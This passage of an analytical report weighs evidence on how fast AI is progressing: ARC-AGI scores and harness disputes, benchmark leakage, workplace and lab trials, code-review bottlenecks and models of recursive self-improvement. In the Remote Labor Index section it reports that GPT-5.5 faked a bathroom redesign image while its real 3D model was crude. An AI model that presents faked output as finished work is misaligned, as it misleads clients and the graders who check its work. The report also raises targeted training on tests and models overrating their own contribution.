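Chollet published the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, and each is different, so memorising old answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds per task on the first version and 300 seconds on the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report of the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

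For its ARC-AGI benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Defenders of rapid progress tend to list the tasks that machines do best, so ARC-AGI helps balance their evidence.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
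| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years. Developers made language models vastly larger in that time, but their scores hardly improved. Models beat the test when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation says that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026.

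The sceptics were therefore right that something was missing, but wrong if they expected it to take long to find. Within months of Chollet's talk, the same companies added reasoning to the same kind of language model. Someone who extended the trend in 2023 would have been right without knowing that reasoning models would be the reason.

Much the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* pointed out how badly o3 did on the new version and connected this to Chollet's view that language models make odd mistakes which developers patch one at a time. The 90.4% score that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) verified came 16 months after the test's release.

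ARC-AGI-3 was a bigger change. It consists of simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what wins, and then do it. The foundation tests models on 55 games that it keeps private and makes deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The score for each level is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many, which would earn 4%, so a score of 0.5% in March meant that the best model was failing to finish almost everything.

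By June, the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, a little over five months after the test's launch. In February, Chollet had guessed that the test would last about a year, though he expected scores to climb fast if companies trained for it.

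### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model's private reasoning is discarded after each move, and only the notes it writes down carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises older parts of the conversation when the conversation gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

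OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again on every turn and could no longer see its oldest moves as the record grew.

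Some odd mistakes that critics collect may have a similar cause. The forum post about o3 describes a game of hangman in which a chatbot denied that its secret word contained any of A, E, I, O, U or Y, then revealed the word to be "schmaltziness". A chatbot with nowhere private to keep a word between turns can't play hangman properly, however intelligent it is.

Sceptics put more weight on the lower score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. When OpenAI objected in July, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons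 fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

A model's score can reflect reasoning built into its harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another, the model scored 0% with or without it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% officially, though this is a vendor's figure about its own product.

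The Provider Adapter, by contrast, only manages memory and contains no strategies for playing the games. It lets Astra keep its thoughts from one move to the next, as the people who took the test could. The 99.9% score therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

The choice between them matters less to the missing-ingredient argument than the publicity suggests. Even at 62.7%, a language model worked out the rules and goals of many games it had never seen. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

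Astra's notes are also relevant to LeCun's objection. It invented a compact shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next, and ARC Prize describes the result as a symbolic world model. LeCun can fairly answer that a small grid where nothing moves until the player does is very different from a kitchen or a street.

### What passing ARC-AGI-3 shows

The foundation says that humans score 100%, but the average person may score less. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the middle performer among those who completed it, so people who gave up do not lower the baseline. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible given how the scoring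 works. Since the private games are harder for people too, Astra probably beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. McLean's definition of human-level AI requires the machine to cost less than a person, so Astra would not meet it here despite winning.

Training aimed at the test is a more serious worry. A company can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour for each number while solving a puzzle, although nobody had told it that the puzzle was from ARC or what the numbers stood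 for.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may also have caused the jump to 30% on ARC-AGI-3, which Anthropic had not explained. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open whether it used targeted training. If the companies did train on similar games, the scores would be weaker evidence of how the models cope with something truly new. The private games make such training harder, but they share a format with the public ones.

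Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning, because models receive the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke harness, because it reasoned that a model that can win with the right strategy must be able to see the board. If perception is the main difficulty, a low score was weaker evidence of a missing ingredient than the designers thought, and a high score is weaker evidence that developers have supplied it.

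According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced after Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI either, because its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Lukas Donkers, who designed some of the games, had already told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that beating the test would not prove a system was AGI, but that people could be confident AGI had not arrived as long as no system had beaten it. A sceptic who relies on such a test loses an argument each time a system beats one version, and gains another when the next version comes out. ARC Prize is already considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

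Defenders of extrapolation emphasize the speed of progress. The first version of the test lasted about five years, the second 16 months and the third five months. Critics named an obstacle in advance three times, and developers overcame it sooner each time. This record is better evidence for extrapolation than a rising average on a miscellaneous set of tests. But the developers knew what each obstacle was and could measure their progress with a score, so the record is much weaker evidence about obstacles that nobody knows how to score.

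### Leaked problems, faulty grading and easy marking

Other benchmarks have had similar problems. Scores on leading ones often reach the maximum within two years of release, and researchers have documented leaked test problems in many widely used ones, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and people checked it.

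SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. Models try to fix 500 real software problems, and automatic tests check the results. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

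That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Faulty grading lowers scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two can partly cancel out. But a model that scores above about 84% must have passed some tests that reject correct solutions. It may have done so by luck or because the solutions those tests expected had leaked.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. Epoch found them in 42% of the problems across all tiers and corrected the collection in June 2026. In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest, was about 5%. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Astra then scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

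The corrections explain only part of this rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and every error made its problem impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version, while the best model scored 5%. Leakage is harder to rule out, because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to most of the original problems. Anthropic had no such arrangement, so its high score is some reassurance.

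Even a clean test with perfect grading measures performance only on the kind of task that people can put in a test. Tasks that a computer can mark are also the ones that suit reinforcement learning, so benchmarks tend to overstate how well AI does on other tasks.

Top scores have so far been harder to reach on newer tests that look more like office work. In one, models have to give figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, gave the right answer on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The questions have right answers, so the test is some way from measuring the open-ended judgement that many jobs need.

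### Problems that nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Open problems are therefore a good check on the scores above, although a few that mathematicians list as open turn out to have a forgotten solution in an old paper.

Epoch AI has built a FrontierMath set from 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of them in the official run, compared with a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. Someone who believes AI is missing an ingredient would predict this gap, because they would expect machines to do very well on problems that a person has already solved and poorly on problems that require a new idea.

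OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades. If the proof holds up, it is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than contest medals. But a company can announce its successes without listing the problems its models failed to solve. Epoch fixed its list in advance and counted the failures, so its result of two in 68 is the better guide to how often AI can solve an open problem it is given.

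AI solved two of the 68 problems, which is under 3%, but the human baseline is zero because mathematicians had not solved any of them. On those two problems, AI did better than the best people in the world had managed.

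## AI in experiments and workplaces

High test scores support the claim that AI will reach human level in all areas, but only if the abilities behind those scores carry over to work. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in controlled trials, real freelance jobs and companies' own records.

### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, leading language models outscored experts on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The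 other 76 had the internet with language models blocked.

The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

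Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, although these analyses are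 weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues later estimated the ratio for the same three tasks at 1.32, with an interval whose upper end, 2.35, is just above the predicted ratio. The experts and forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, and probably how much the models would help.

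Some of the trouble came from the models, which often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The participants also contributed, since a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The trial measured what beginners can do with AI, and experts may be able to do much more with the same system. It also tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. The trial is good evidence that test scores overstated how much AI helped in practice at the time, but poor evidence of how much it would help a beginner now.

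### Programmers with and without AI

Sceptics have often cited a trial by METR, the group behind the time-horizon chart, because it found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

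That result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used AI tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

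Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 17%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the benefit is probably larger than its figures show, but calls the figures very weak evidence of the benefit's size. Researchers running such a trial must find people willing to work without the tool, which gets harder as the tool improves. The sceptics' best-known experimental evidence is therefore out of date, and no clear result has replaced it.

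### How the Remote Labor Index scores a job

Another approach is to give AI a whole job that a professional has already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

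Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

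The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. The best rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Some of the rise may be due to a better set-up. The center now gives each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts, but it did not measure how much these changes contributed.

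Another sixfold rise would take the rate to 100% by about March 2027, but scores level off near 100%. If the odds of success instead grew by the same factor every eight months, the rate would be about 58% in March 2027 and 91% by the end of that year. Both forecasts fit the same two data points, and both assume that the remaining projects are like the ones AI has already completed. AI may have completed the projects that suited it best.

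The results also count against using METR's time horizons as a guide to work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer, whereas on METR's tasks they did. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Even if models had a one-month time horizon in programming, an employer could not infer from it whether they could do an afternoon's music transcription.

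The center also tried replacing its human graders with an AI grader, after adjusting it to match their overall pass rate on older AI models. The AI grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human graders had passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and AI is still poor at using 3D software. Tests with AI graders can therefore exaggerate progress, especially for the newest systems.

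The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so a perfect score would not mean that AI could do every remote job. But it also leaves out some work that may suit AI well, such as back-end programming, because graders could not easily check it on the project's website. The index is a hard test of a wide range of freelance work, with a lot of design, audio and video, but it does not represent everything people do at a computer.

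### Why GDPval gives a different picture

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, tests models on tasks from a wide range of professions. Human graders compare the model's answer with a professional's. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, then the leading model, matched or beat the professional in 47% of comparisons. In the same year, no system scored above 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

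Both tests compare AI with professionals, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. GDPval gives the model detailed instructions for a self-contained task. The Remote Labor Index uses clients' real briefs, which often omit details, and requires a complete project. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work such as writing, web search and administration, which many jobs share. Language models are much better at these than at producing a consistent set of architectural drawings.

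A consultant might spend a day finding out what a client wants, a day writing the report and a day revising it after a meeting. A model that writes the report as well as the consultant would do well on GDPval, but it would have done only one of the three days' work. GDPval is a better guide to how much AI can help such a person, while the Remote Labor Index is more useful for judging whether it can replace a freelancer.

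Neither benchmark is enough to show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined for high scores to imply that AI could take over a profession.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, which requires the models to gather context for themselves. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, which does not mean they completed 65% of the jobs. The Remote Labor Index team had also tried detailed criteria, but dropped them because work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

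### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

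The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, but they do not claim to know its exact size.

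The developers probably weren't simply gaming the public target, although such targets tempt people to inflate their numbers. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than other changes, so trivial additions are unlikely to explain the gain. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the extra code was.

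The gain was 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from no gain. This difference may help reconcile the study with METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on mature projects. Much of the world's important software is old, so gains in new code may be a poor guide to gains elsewhere.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It did not limit its developers' use of the tools, and monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and his colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

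### How a bottleneck absorbs a gain

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A bottleneck could produce those figures. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and releases them all, because its reviewers can check up to 130. AI then lets the team write 280 changes a week, a rise of 180%. The reviewers can check only 130, so releases rise by 30% and the other 150 changes join a queue. Doubling the number of reviewers would then double releases, but doubling the team's writing speed again would not increase them.

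Code review came under the same pressure at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company managed this mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without any comment.

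Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company fully understands.

Bottlenecks weaken the sceptics' case in one respect. If software releases can stay nearly flat while AI writes more and more of the code, flat releases are not evidence that AI has stopped improving. Output can then jump when somebody removes the bottleneck, perhaps by automating that stage too. But bottlenecks also weaken the case for expecting rapid economic change, because many stages are much harder to automate than code review. For example, a drug company that analyses trial results faster still has to wait just as long for patients to respond to the treatment.

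### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on delays like these. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in what AI can do, the development of useful applications, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the later stages to be slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

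"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The paper also cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though most used it so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

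They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars to explain why applications can take so long. Both improve by practising and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed only hours because it could play games against itself at great speed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where each expansion had to be safe before the next could begin.

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to begin improving itself within about two to ten years, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Another study found that legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project thinks the boldest adopters will determine how quickly AI spreads. It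 also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars, arguing that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned from experience as efficiently as people do would not need two decades.

The surveys show that people try AI quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny. But the surveys do not measure how much work depends on it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to review one treatment plan a month counts as a user, just like one who consults it for every patient. The driving example is a better reply because it shows that the delay is not inherent in the task. But that reply works only if AI becomes much more efficient at learning, which is one of the things the two sides disagree about.

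The study by He and colleagues offers some evidence for both sides. Even with eager management and no limit on use, the company took ten months to double its output of pull requests, and developers benefited more as they gained experience with the tools. Yet ten months is much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for high-stakes uses, though the work was not especially dangerous or heavily regulated.

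The AI Futures Project mainly replies that a few adopters matter more than all the others. If AI companies use their own models to speed up AI research, capability could rise rapidly while hospitals and law firms are still deciding what to buy. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools well, so most of the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has long relied on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually rather than reach a sudden turning point. The project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous growth can still be very fast.

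Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy within a few years, but it does not by itself show that capability will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so it cannot also be evidence that capability will improve slowly.

They do have separate arguments about capability, predicting, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' result on raising donations is some evidence against the second prediction, although giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

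Slow adoption could also slow progress in AI capabilities, because AI companies need revenue to pay for larger models and some skills may require experience that a system can get only by doing the work. A sceptic who argues this would need evidence that money or experience is running short, and low AI use in hospitals is not evidence of either.

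## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products. The effect of those products on AI research matters most to the last of the four steps, from human level to far beyond it, because recursive self-improvement is the main proposed way to take that step within a few years. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes superintelligence arriving soon after machines take over AI research as "almost the default story of AI progress".

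Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how AI could speed up AI research, a scenario that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has studied. Davidson thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of AI could design the next. This can happen only if AI is able to do the research and the research keeps producing advances as the easy discoveries run out.

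### When feedback leads to acceleration

Economists describe the loop with an equation for software efficiency, A, which is how much AI developers can get out of a given amount of computing power:

growth rate of A = k · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves, which reflects Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find.

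If AI supplies the effort, S rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last when r is 0.7, and 0.81 times as long when r is 1.3. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

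| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | 4 weeks | 28 months |

In this model, machines can keep designing better machines forever while each improvement takes longer than the last, so the explosion Good took for granted doesn't necessarily follow. But even in the slow case, efficiency grows about a thousandfold in 15 years, so a low r counts more against a sudden explosion than against superintelligence.

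When r is 1.3, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 months, which no real system could achieve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. It also emphasises the time needed for each cycle of AI improvement. If training and testing a new model takes three months, a doubling that depends on a new model cannot happen in four weeks, however large r is.

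### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year. For research effort, they base this on the leading companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips, which have both grown at roughly that rate. This makes r equal to 1, which is the threshold.

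That does not deserve much weight. The other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

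Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies publish little about what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing more than threefold a year, and efficiency is not, r is lower than the table implies.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

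Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to limits on hardware. AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

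Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its staff already propose more than 100 good ones. A million artificial researchers could choose the experiments more carefully and learn more from each result, but they could still run only 100 a week. The gain depends on how far good judgement can replace experiments. One study tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive.

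More efficient software also lets researchers run each experiment with less computing power, which helps if small experiments are informative. But they may not be informative. Work that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computing power. With computing power fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect unless computing power also increases.

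Another possible explanation for this evidence is that companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without the extra chips.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work and leave the others as bottlenecks. Some parts also have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when it reaches a part that AI has not improved.

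### What the companies have measured

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, which is narrower than a feedback loop. The company says it has not achieved this.

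A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean a large speed-up. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI reduces that to zero, they work only about 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the bottleneck, as it did in ordinary software firms.

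Anthropic published a broader measure in September, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

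Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The models may overrate their own contribution, and the records may not show how much thinking a person did before typing a prompt. The index can also jump when ability rises smoothly. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could move most of them up to it at about the same time. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is large, and the models would have to overrate their contribution heavily to account for all of it.

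That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In May, the agents were still working fewer hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase was not due to the agents alone.

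Humans intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. An agent that needs correcting twice may still save a researcher most of a day, but a company cannot yet run a million copies of it as independent researchers. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it does not expect research as a whole to speed up by as much as these figures.

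This supports Naam's view that benchmark time horizons overstate what agents can do on real research tasks, because many shorter tasks still need a person to step in.

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

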